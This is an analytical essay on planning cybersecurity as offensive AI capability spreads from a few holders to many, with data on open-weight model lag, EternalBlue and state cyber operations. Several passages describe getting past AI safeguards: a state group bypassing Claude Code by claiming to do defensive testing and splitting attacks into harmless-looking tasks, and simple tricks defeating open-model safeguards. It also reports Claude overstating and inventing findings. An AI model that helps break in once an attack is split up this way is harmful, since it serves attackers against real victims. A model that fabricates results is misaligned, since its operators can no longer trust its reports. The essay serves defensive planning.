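# Planning security before and after offensive AI capability spreads from a few holders to many

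## The planning problem: two periods and one budget

Offensive AI capability is the ability of an AI system to find software flaws and break into networks with little human help, or to help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Each new level of capability appears first in a few places, such as an AI company or a state's intelligence service. Later almost anyone can get it, because it becomes cheaper to reproduce and because tools leak. Security planners in a ministry, a hospital group or a software firm have to prepare for both situations with one budget. The attackers, the likely victims and the defences worth buying differ between the two situations, and nobody knows when the first will give way to the second.

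### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a program do something its makers never intended, such as hand over data or run the outsider's commands. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of the mistake. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit used to be a barrier for attackers. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a syndicated Washington Post report from 2017, explained that turning a flaw into a tool takes "time and talent", whereas even a novice can do damage with a finished exploit. With an AI model that writes exploits, an attacker needs much less talent and less time.

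A patch is a software maker's correction of a flaw, and it protects users only once they install it. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and reaching users, during which attackers can study the fix to work out what was wrong. A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists when attackers first use it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's announcement of a programme to secure important software, uses the word more loosely for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about. A count of zero-days in that looser sense includes every such flaw discovered, and most of them may never have been used in an attack.

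The difference between closed and open-weight AI models matters for planning. A closed model runs on computers its developer controls, so the developer can monitor use and withdraw access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it once it is published.

Attackers can misuse closed models too. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article based on a 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group bypassed the safety restrictions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it against roughly thirty targets, automating 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. Because the model was closed, however, Anthropic was in a position to notice the misuse.

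### One level of capability, two periods

The concentrated period is when only a few states, or laboratories that states can influence, hold a given offensive AI capability. The diffused period begins once that same capability has become available to criminals, small states and individuals. Both definitions refer to one fixed level of capability, and forgetting this causes much confusion.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two things a policy can target. One is the frontier, the best model at any given time, which few can train because the cost rises every year. The other is a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. That capability may be enormously expensive when it first appears, but the cost of matching it then drops fast. By Toner's account, it is often only a couple of years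 before a task that needed a world-class computing cluster runs on a gaming chip in a laptop. She calls this interval an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and have some time to prepare. Slowing the spread lengthens the buffer by delaying its end, and better forecasting lengthens it by letting defenders start preparing before the capability exists.

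The Just Security article offers a usable example of a fixed level. It defines "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" as systems that can conduct, at minimum, operations that now take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and a budget of at least a million dollars. A planner can ask who is above that threshold today and who will be next year. The term "advanced AI hacking" can't be used this way because its meaning changes with every release.

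Offensive AI capability has advanced quickly. In tests by the security firm Irregular, cited by Just Security, frontier models scored near zero on expert-level offensive challenges until mid-2025 and 60 per cent by late that autumn. In February 2026 OpenAI rated a model "High" for cyber risk for the first time, and in April Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. In September OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model but reserved the full cyber capability for a limited group of testers (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI considered Astra well ahead of its GPT-5.6 Sol at cyber tasks (Forlini, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026).

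Each of these steps opened a new concentrated period while older levels of capability kept spreading. A planner is therefore normally in both periods at once, because only a few hold this year's capability while last year's is everywhere. The exact line between the two is open to dispute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026), Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. Detecting one flaw that has already been announced takes less capability than finding thousands unaided, but that lower level of capability had evidently spread.

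The organisation with the best model is usually not the one under attack. A small hospital gains nothing from a frontier model until somebody turns it into a product the hospital can install and run. This weakens the argument that only the frontier matters because whoever has the best model can use it to defend against anything weaker, though Toner thinks that can work to some extent in some cases.

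### Who holds it first

In 2026 the first known holders of offensive AI capability were companies, and they chose who else got access. The usual view, which Just Security shares, is that states get it first. Just Security argues that governments have the strongest incentives to build autonomous attack systems, and that a mid-tier criminal group might later acquire skills that today belong to the elite hacking unit of the US National Security Agency.

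Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and decided against general release. It gave access to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company began admitting about 150 more organisations in June, each of which had to meet set requirements. Government agencies also joined as users. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had briefed US officials before the announcement and that the NSA received access.

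The US government then overrode the company's choice. On June 12 it ordered restrictions on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew them. Two weeks later the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, more than 100 by one source's count, without revealing how it would vet them (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June, about three weeks after imposing them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Meanwhile, some early users of Mythos had kept their access. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that US security firms had access and a European agency did not.

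For a planner the most welcome change is notice. A state with a secret hacking tool has every reason to stay quiet about it. A company with a model to sell announces it, and Anthropic also reported flaws to the people who could fix them. (A state may of course hold something comparable in secret, so "companies first" describes only the public record.)

The less welcome change is that an organisation must also plan for access to the defensive tool. It has to know whose access list it needs to be on, what the entry requirements are, and what it will do if a government order removes it from the list. Daniel Privitera, founder of the Berlin non-profit KIRA, said in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* that Europe had no plan for securing such access. People also disagree about who should decide who gets it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected in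 the same article to companies making these choices instead of regulators, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected during the June restrictions to "the government picking the customers".

### EternalBlue: from one holder to many in 2017

The transition from the first period to the second can be very short. The best-documented case, EternalBlue, predates modern AI. It was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows' network file sharing, and the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Former employees told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the Daily Herald, that the intelligence haul was "unreal". In the early years, a senior supervisor had to approve each target. The former employees also knew the danger, and one said that if a target discovered the exploit and used it against the United States, the entire Department of Defense would be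 vulnerable.

The NSA learned that its hacking tool EternalBlue had been stolen and warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. On April 14, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download. On May 12, 28 days later, the WannaCry worm used it to spread from machine to machine, encrypting files and demanding payment. On June 27, 74 days after the leak, a second worm, NotPetya, also used it. The White House later blamed the Russian military for NotPetya and put the damage at billions of dollars.

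NotPetya did not depend on EternalBlue. According to CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, the worm had several ways of spreading, and in most cases the most effective was stealing passwords and other credentials from infected machines. Its operators reached the first victims through a Ukrainian tax program, and they had broken into the company behind it as early as April 14, the day of the leak. The first big users of the exploit were also not ordinary criminals. A North Korean group was suspected of WannaCry, and a known piece of banking malware adopted the exploit only in September. The events of 2017 are therefore good evidence of how fast a finished tool spreads once it leaks, but weaker evidence of how fast petty criminals start using it.

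The holder may also misjudge when its monopoly ended. According to later reporting, a Chinese hacking group called Buckeye was using the same exploit from March 2016, a year before the patch.

EternalBlue was a single exploit, and one patch stopped it on every machine that installed the patch. Offensive AI is harder to defend against in this respect, because no single patch can stop a model that finds new flaws and writes new exploits.

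### The choice, and why it cannot wait

Just Security describes a choice between putting more into "transformative efforts", such as rewriting large bodies of code in memory-safe languages, and putting more into ready-made tools for vulnerable organisations. Memory-safe languages prevent a program from reading or writing outside the memory it is entitled to use, so a rewrite can remove a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found yet. This protects against both states and amateur attackers, but it is slow. Ready-made help, such as a tool that tells a water utility what equipment it has and which patches to install first, works sooner and goes to the organisations most exposed once the capability spreads. But it may become outdated quickly, and the wrong tool makes matters worse. The open-source project cURL, for example, had to stop paying rewards for bug reports after a flood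 of poor AI-generated ones.

According to the article, both are worth having, and their balance and urgency should depend on an assessment of who will get the capability, what they can target, and when. That seems right, but it leaves the planner with a difficulty, because measures start protecting people only some time after they are paid for.

Lead time is how long a defensive measure takes to start protecting anyone after the decision to fund it. The *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public-spending auditor, illustrates this with the WannaCry worm's effect on the NHS, England's public health service. In 2014 the health department and the Cabinet Office told hospital trusts that they needed "robust plans" to stop using Windows XP and other outdated systems by April 2015. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, sent out critical alerts in March and April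 2017 that told organisations to install the patch. It had by then inspected 88 of the 236 trusts, and none had passed. The worm arrived on May 12 and disrupted at least 80 trusts. An estimated 19,000 appointments were cancelled, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched 59 days before the attack. Properly managed firewalls would have kept the worm out of even unpatched systems. The lead time was mostly organisational, because NHS Digital had no power to make trusts act and the department had no formal way of checking whether they had. Many machines outside the NHS had also gone without the update. Two days after the attack, Microsoft's president conceded in a post, *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, that updating can be "a formidable practical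 challenge" for customers.

The United States suffered relatively little damage, partly because the military and many other institutions had replaced or updated their most vulnerable software during the years the NSA was using the exploit. Critics quoted in the Washington Post report asked what would have happened if the leak had come in 2014, before that work began.

If a capability will spread at date *D* and a measure has lead time *L*, the measure must be funded by *D* − *L* to be working when the spread comes. Suppose the spread is 18 months away. A rewriting project that takes three years leaves an 18-month gap in protection if work starts today, and a gap of two and a half years if the planner first waits a year. A measure that takes six months can wait that year and still be ready. Delay therefore does the most harm to measures with long lead times, and a planner who holds out for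 a firm date of spread will end up buying quick ones by default. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years", while it expected AI capabilities to advance substantially within months.

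## How fast offensive AI capability spreads

In 2026, evaluators found that AI models anyone can download were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber attack. This lag limits how long defenders have to prepare. It can vary because capability spreads by several routes, some much faster than others.

### Routes of spread

Offensive capability spreads most slowly through cheaper training. Better chips lower the price of computation and better algorithms get more from each unit of it, so the cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model of a given performance. The performance effect is that an actor who spends the same sum gets a better model. Suppose matching a certain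 hacking capability costs $1 billion today and the cost halves every year. After five years it costs about $31 million, which many companies and states could afford. But a laboratory that still spends $1 billion then gets 32 times as much for its money, and probably has capabilities that nobody else has.

Toner's distinction between the frontier and a fixed capability matters for planning. The performance effect may keep a big-spending government's laboratories ahead for years. But because of the access effect, a government trying to keep a particular hacking capability from criminals can only delay its spread.

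Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. They pay only to run it. This still takes serious hardware, and for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran that Chinese open-weight model on data-centre chips. But anyone can rent such chips. The developer's safeguards offer little protection. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step, and anyone with a copy can remove the refusals entirely. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that simple tricks got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the model's successor, between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

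A developer that is behind can also use distillation, which means giving a stronger, closed model many tasks and training its own model to imitate the answers. Keeping the stronger model's weights secret doesn't prevent this, although its owner can watch for suspicious customers and cut them off.

Theft would remove the lag. A model's weights are files, and whoever copies them has the whole capability the same day, without the monitoring that the owner runs on its own servers. A state that steals them in secret adds one holder without the public knowing. If it then leaks the files, anyone can get them, as happened with the EternalBlue exploit in April 2017. Evaluators can test only released models, so measurements of the lag miss this risk and planners have to allow for it separately.

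Models that are already public can also become more dangerous. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it check its work and try again. Iozzo found in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder targets, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. Post-training, the training a developer does after building the base model, mattered more than the model's architecture. GLM-5.1, which differs from GLM-5 in its post-training but has the same base model, matched Opus on all targets.

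GLM-5.3 is a bigger example of the same thing. Its developer, the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training on an unchanged base model, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* says Z.ai let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reported that its score on a test of exploit writing more than doubled in two months. GLM-5.2's weights were public throughout, so in principle another well-funded group could have done the same without telling anyone. An evaluator's rating of an open-weight model on its release day is therefore a minimum for what the model can do after further training.

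### Measuring the lag

Evaluators measure the lag by counting the months between the release of an open-weight model and the release of a closed model that did about as well on the same tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such estimate in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

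AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a single skill such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code). A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of the tasks, while eight required an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier.

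The other kind was the cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole attack alone. On one range, The Last Ones, the attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them.

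The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was clearly weaker on The Last Ones, but an attacker can make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. A criminal who doesn't care which of a thousand firms they breach may prefer the cheaper model.

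CAISI used different tests and also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, and so four months behind. But GLM-5.2 scored well below Claude Mythos Preview, then the best model in CAISI's comparison, on ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and scores how powerful an exploit the model builds from each. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent.

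Epoch AI, a research group, combines many cyber tests into one index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind that figure in a newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). Most of the difference between Epoch's figure and AISI's shorter lag seems to come from how they count. Epoch's figure runs from March or April to mid-October, when Epoch published it, and grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model. AISI counts from release to release, which gives a lag of four or five months for GLM-5.3, since Z.ai announced it in August. The release-to-release count is more useful for planning because it estimates how long a new capability stays out of general reach.

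Another study rated tasks by how long human professionals need for them. It put GLM-5, an older Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind, according to a newsletter that 4o4-ai reposted. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026, so open models are not much further behind in hacking than in general ability.

On December 8, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new ranges with stronger defences. The first, Doing Life, is a small company network with real-time antivirus on every machine and weak login methods switched off. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 tries and Mythos 5 in 2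 of 10. Ten tries each are too few to rank the two models. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the cost as about $42 per successful run.

Moonshot tried to reduce its model's hacking ability by cutting hacking data before publishing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Much of that ability may come with general programming ability, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

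| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
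| Barry, Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (March and April 2026) | 6–7 months, counted from October |
| AISI, three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |

AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while openly available models had become more capable. An official who tracks only the gap would see little change between July and December. But the rise in capability matters to a hospital, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model to reach this level on AISI's ranges, can sometimes take over a small network that follows basic security guidance.

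### From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

In one case, offensive AI capability went from restricted to downloadable between two known dates. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organisations (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). In July, open models still appeared far behind. CAISI found that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, while leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

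Three weeks later, on August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners got access in the meantime. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The announcement came 129 days after that of Mythos Preview. Including the two-week delay, the capability took about 143 days, a little under five months, to spread from a few holders to many.

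Whether GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos Preview depends on the test. In Anthropic's comparison of September 29, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if open-weight models look reckless, but it has no obvious interest in exaggerating a rival's capability. Among government evaluators, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in a September 17 assessment that Fasano and colleagues quote. Japan's AI Safety Institute confirmed that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

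Long attacks were harder for GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular tested it on thirteen scenarios that require many dependent steps, and it completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same progression begin in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That would put open models about eight months behind closed ones.

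CyberGym, a benchmark built on known flaws, is at the other extreme. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on it and Mythos 5, then two months old, scored 83.8, which suggests the lag had shrunk to two months. noze objects that a high CyberGym score is not the same as finding new vulnerabilities, and cites the benchmark's own paper, in which manual checks reduced 759 crashes to 9 confirmed zero-days.

So the same model was two, five or eight months behind, depending on the task. Planners should use the figure for the step that currently limits the attackers they worry about. An organisation with many unpatched internet-facing machines is exposed as soon as models can write exploits cheaply. One that has divided its network into separate zones has until models can carry out the long attacks, and probably somewhat longer.

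### What the tests leave out

AISI's ranges in July had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Both open and closed models would do worse against a well-run network. These easy conditions probably distort the estimate of what the models can do more than the estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, because both were tested under them.

Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, affects the measured lag between open and closed models. AISI made no special effort to tune the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. For its capability tests, CAISI switched off the extra safeguards around the closed models but left every model's built-in refusals in place. An attacker can remove those refusals from an open model. Both choices make open models look further behind than they would be if a determined attacker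 used them.

Memorisation makes it harder to compare the skill of open and closed models. When Irregular had models look for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, GLM-5.3 often reconstructed the original code from its training. This contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that reviewers examined. A model that can reproduce the correct version can spot the change without much skill at finding bugs. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it's hard to say whether memorisation favours open or closed models.

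Criminals also take time to start using what they can download. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that the big change would come from agents that help with many tasks at once. If so, gangs have to reorganise their work, which takes time. Blanco reports that on October 6, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. That is weak evidence of safety, because a model running on an attacker's own machines leaves no record with its developer. By the end of the month, after a wave of critical flaws, Lambert was reconsidering his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

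As a rough guide, attackers with suspected state links used EternalBlue within weeks of the leak, while ordinary banking malware used it only after about five months. A planner worried about petty crime may have some extra months, but it would be unwise to count on them. Attackers had already used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government by mid-August, before the weights of GLM-5.3 were released.

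### From lag to preparation time

A lag of five months doesn't give anybody five months to prepare. Some of it passes before defenders know that the capability exists, and more of it passes while they decide what to do. If *G* is the lag, *R* the time it takes to recognise the capability and *C* the time it takes to choose a response, the usable time is

*U* = *G* − *R* − *C*

A measure will be ready only if its lead time is no longer than *U*.

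Recognition can be quick. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's abilities together with the model, so *R* was zero for anyone paying attention. When a developer reveals less, defenders have to wait for an evaluator. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the release. Deciding often takes longer. *G* was 143 days for Mythos Preview, so an organisation that took a month to decide had 113 days left, while one that waited 90 days for a quarterly budget meeting had 53 days left.

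The same calculation applies to a newer capability. On December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, AISI reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened company network in every run they completed. Nobody had planted a way in, and both models did original security research to find one. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never taken over the network. The task was easier because the models' safeguards were off, no defenders were active, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

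These estimates assume that GPT-6 Astra was released around mid-September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra around mid-November. If open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, the lag AISI gives, one would match GPT-6 Astra between mid-January and mid-April 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra between mid-March and mid-June. An error of two weeks in either release date would shift the corresponding range by two weeks. If recognition dates from AISI's report, it came about two and a half months after the older model's release and half a month after the newer one's.

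| Clock starts with | Usable time if deciding takes one month | Usable time if deciding takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.5 to 3.5 months | −1.5 to 1.5 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.5 to 5.5 months | 0.5 to 3.5 months |

A negative number means that the capability arrives before the decision. The row for GPT-6 Astra is the one to plan by, because that model could already do the job in question. On that row, even an organisation that decides by January 1 can finish only measures that take a few weeks, or three and a half months if it is lucky, before the capability arrives. A measure with a six-month lead time would be ready in July 2027, after the latest date in the range for either model.

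An organisation can shorten *R* by acting on earlier and vaguer warnings. In September, OpenAI described Astra as well ahead of its predecessor at cyber tasks. Anyone who started planning then gained more than two months, but risked preparing for an improvement that outside tests would not confirm.

All of this is a projection. As of December 8, no open-weight model was known to have completed Zero Energy, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had failed when tested on it. The lag of 4 to 7 months comes from older and smaller advances, and AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview within five months, which is some reason to expect the pattern to continue. Developers' plans also support this expectation. In June, Z.ai was planning an open model to rival Anthropic's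 Fable by the end of the year, according to thenote.app's *China's new open-source model*, and in August GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, though not on ExploitBench.

But Zero Energy may require abilities that post-training an existing base model can't supply, which would lengthen the lag. The lag would also lengthen if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, or if governments found a way to delay them. It could end at any time if someone stole a capable model's weights.

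## Hedges while few hold the capability

While few actors hold the capability, a defender faces few attackers, and most of them are states or groups working for states. A state picks its targets for a reason and can wait years for the right moment. Which defences are worth buying depends on what the state wants from the defender's network.

### What states do with access

States use cyber operations mostly for espionage. The 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber agents, which Just Security's article drew on, cites a dataset of publicly attributed state operations. About 60 per cent collected intelligence, 28 per cent caused disruption and 11 per cent did more serious damage. The true share of espionage may be higher, because quiet theft is easier to miss than a server outage.

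States also break into systems and do nothing visible, so that they already have access when a crisis comes. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, a website on the market for software flaws, cites a 2024 advisory about the Chinese group Volt Typhoon, which had had access to US critical infrastructure for "five years or more". Lasting access is also useful for espionage. Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, got into nine US telecommunications companies and the systems they use to carry out wiretap requests.

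Sabotage means disabling or destroying something through its computers. The standard example is Stuxnet, malware that destroyed about 1,000 of the several thousand centrifuges running at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The attack delayed Iran's nuclear programme but didn't stop it.

Coercion, or threatening damage to make another government give way, has the worst record. According to a study cited in the report on autonomous agents, cyber operations between rival states won political concessions only 4 per cent of the time from 2000 to 2014. Even those successes typically needed sanctions or military threats as well.

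### What AI changes, and why states may still hold back

The report on autonomous agents predicts that AI will change sabotage most. Sabotage has been rare largely because it takes a lot of skilled labour. Operators have to tailor each attack to one target's equipment, maintain access for months or years, and start again if a software update breaks the attack. An AI agent could do much of this work in many networks at once. It could look for new flaws when old ones are patched, and it would need little contact with its operators, which would make it harder to detect.

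AI could also make it easier to destroy data on a mass scale. A worm like NotPetya needs a rare kind of exploit that works on many millions of machines and gives full control of each without the user clicking on anything. An attacker with AI agents could instead combine lesser flaws, different ones in each organisation, and then wipe all the victims' data at the same moment.

Physical destruction remains difficult, partly because many plants have mechanical safeguards, such as pressure-relief valves, that no computer can override. The attackers who planted the Triton malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety controllers accidentally shut the plant down twice, which exposed the attack. Stuxnet's makers reportedly had to test it on real centrifuges. Stopping a plant by erasing its controllers' programming is easier, and recovery may take weeks because engineers often have to reprogram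 the devices one by one.

The report predicts more espionage operations and a higher success rate. An AI agent inside a network could sort documents and send out only the valuable ones, so defenders would see less traffic. But spying already worked well, so the change would be smaller. Coercion would hardly change, because a state that proves it has access to a rival's power grid also shows the rival which access to shut off.

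Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, see more scope for coercion. They expect states to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water because the threat of mass disruption is useful. Small powers might want a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy cuts off their government. A state could announce a dead hand without revealing where it is, which avoids part of the secrecy problem, but its enemy still could not check that it works.

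The report on autonomous agents nevertheless predicts that states would hold back from the most damaging attacks they could launch. They would damage each other's networks more often, but only as far as they thought they could without starting a wider conflict. Malware can also spread to the attacker's own side. NotPetya, which the White House blamed on the Russian military, hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. A destructive attack is also easy to notice, so the attacker loses access that might have supplied intelligence for years. And governments may distrust early agents that they can't reliably control.

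A panellist quoted in Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* calls one form of this restraint the "glass house" effect: every state is vulnerable, so none wants to attack. It may not last through a war, when states worry less about retaliation. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that it also depends on attackers expecting to be caught. Agents that imitate another country's hackers would weaken that expectation. An agent sent into a rival's military network might also accidentally disturb systems connected to nuclear command, leaving little time to explain. A planner can therefore count on some restraint in peacetime but much less in a crisis, which is when a state would use the access it had been saving.

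### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a state using AI in this way. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it, and banned accounts as it found them. The Chinese state-sponsored group behind the campaign had targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

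The operators told Claude they worked for security firms carrying out defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own, gave them to separate copies of Claude, and tracked the overall attack. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to get further into the target's systems, and the choice of what to take.

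In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit for it and explore the network behind it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. That figure measures effort, and the remaining 10 to 20 per cent included the decisions about whom to attack and how far to go.

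Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work or secrets that turned out to be public, so its operators had to check the results. The group relied mostly on free tools that security testers use every day. After getting the intelligence it wanted, the group appears to have passed its access to other teams for longer operations.

### How much AI adds for a capable state

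Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, takes the same campaign as evidence that AI adds little for a capable state. He distinguishes efficiency, doing more with less work, from effectiveness, reliably getting into a chosen system and producing the intended effect unnoticed. He thinks AI models are good at detection, which defenders depend on, but poor at the deception attackers need. Most of the attacks in the campaign failed, and the free tools were ones that a well-equipped defender can recognise. A state that needed access to one particular ministry, rather than to any of 30 targets, would probably have failed. Maschmeyer adds that Anthropic had a commercial reason to play up its model's abilities and gave no technical details for outsiders to check.

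One of the Golden Gate panellists said that state hackers can already attack infrastructure cheaply without AI, but that a lack of intelligence about the target generally holds them back. For example, an intruder who controls a substation's computer still has to know what each breaker does.

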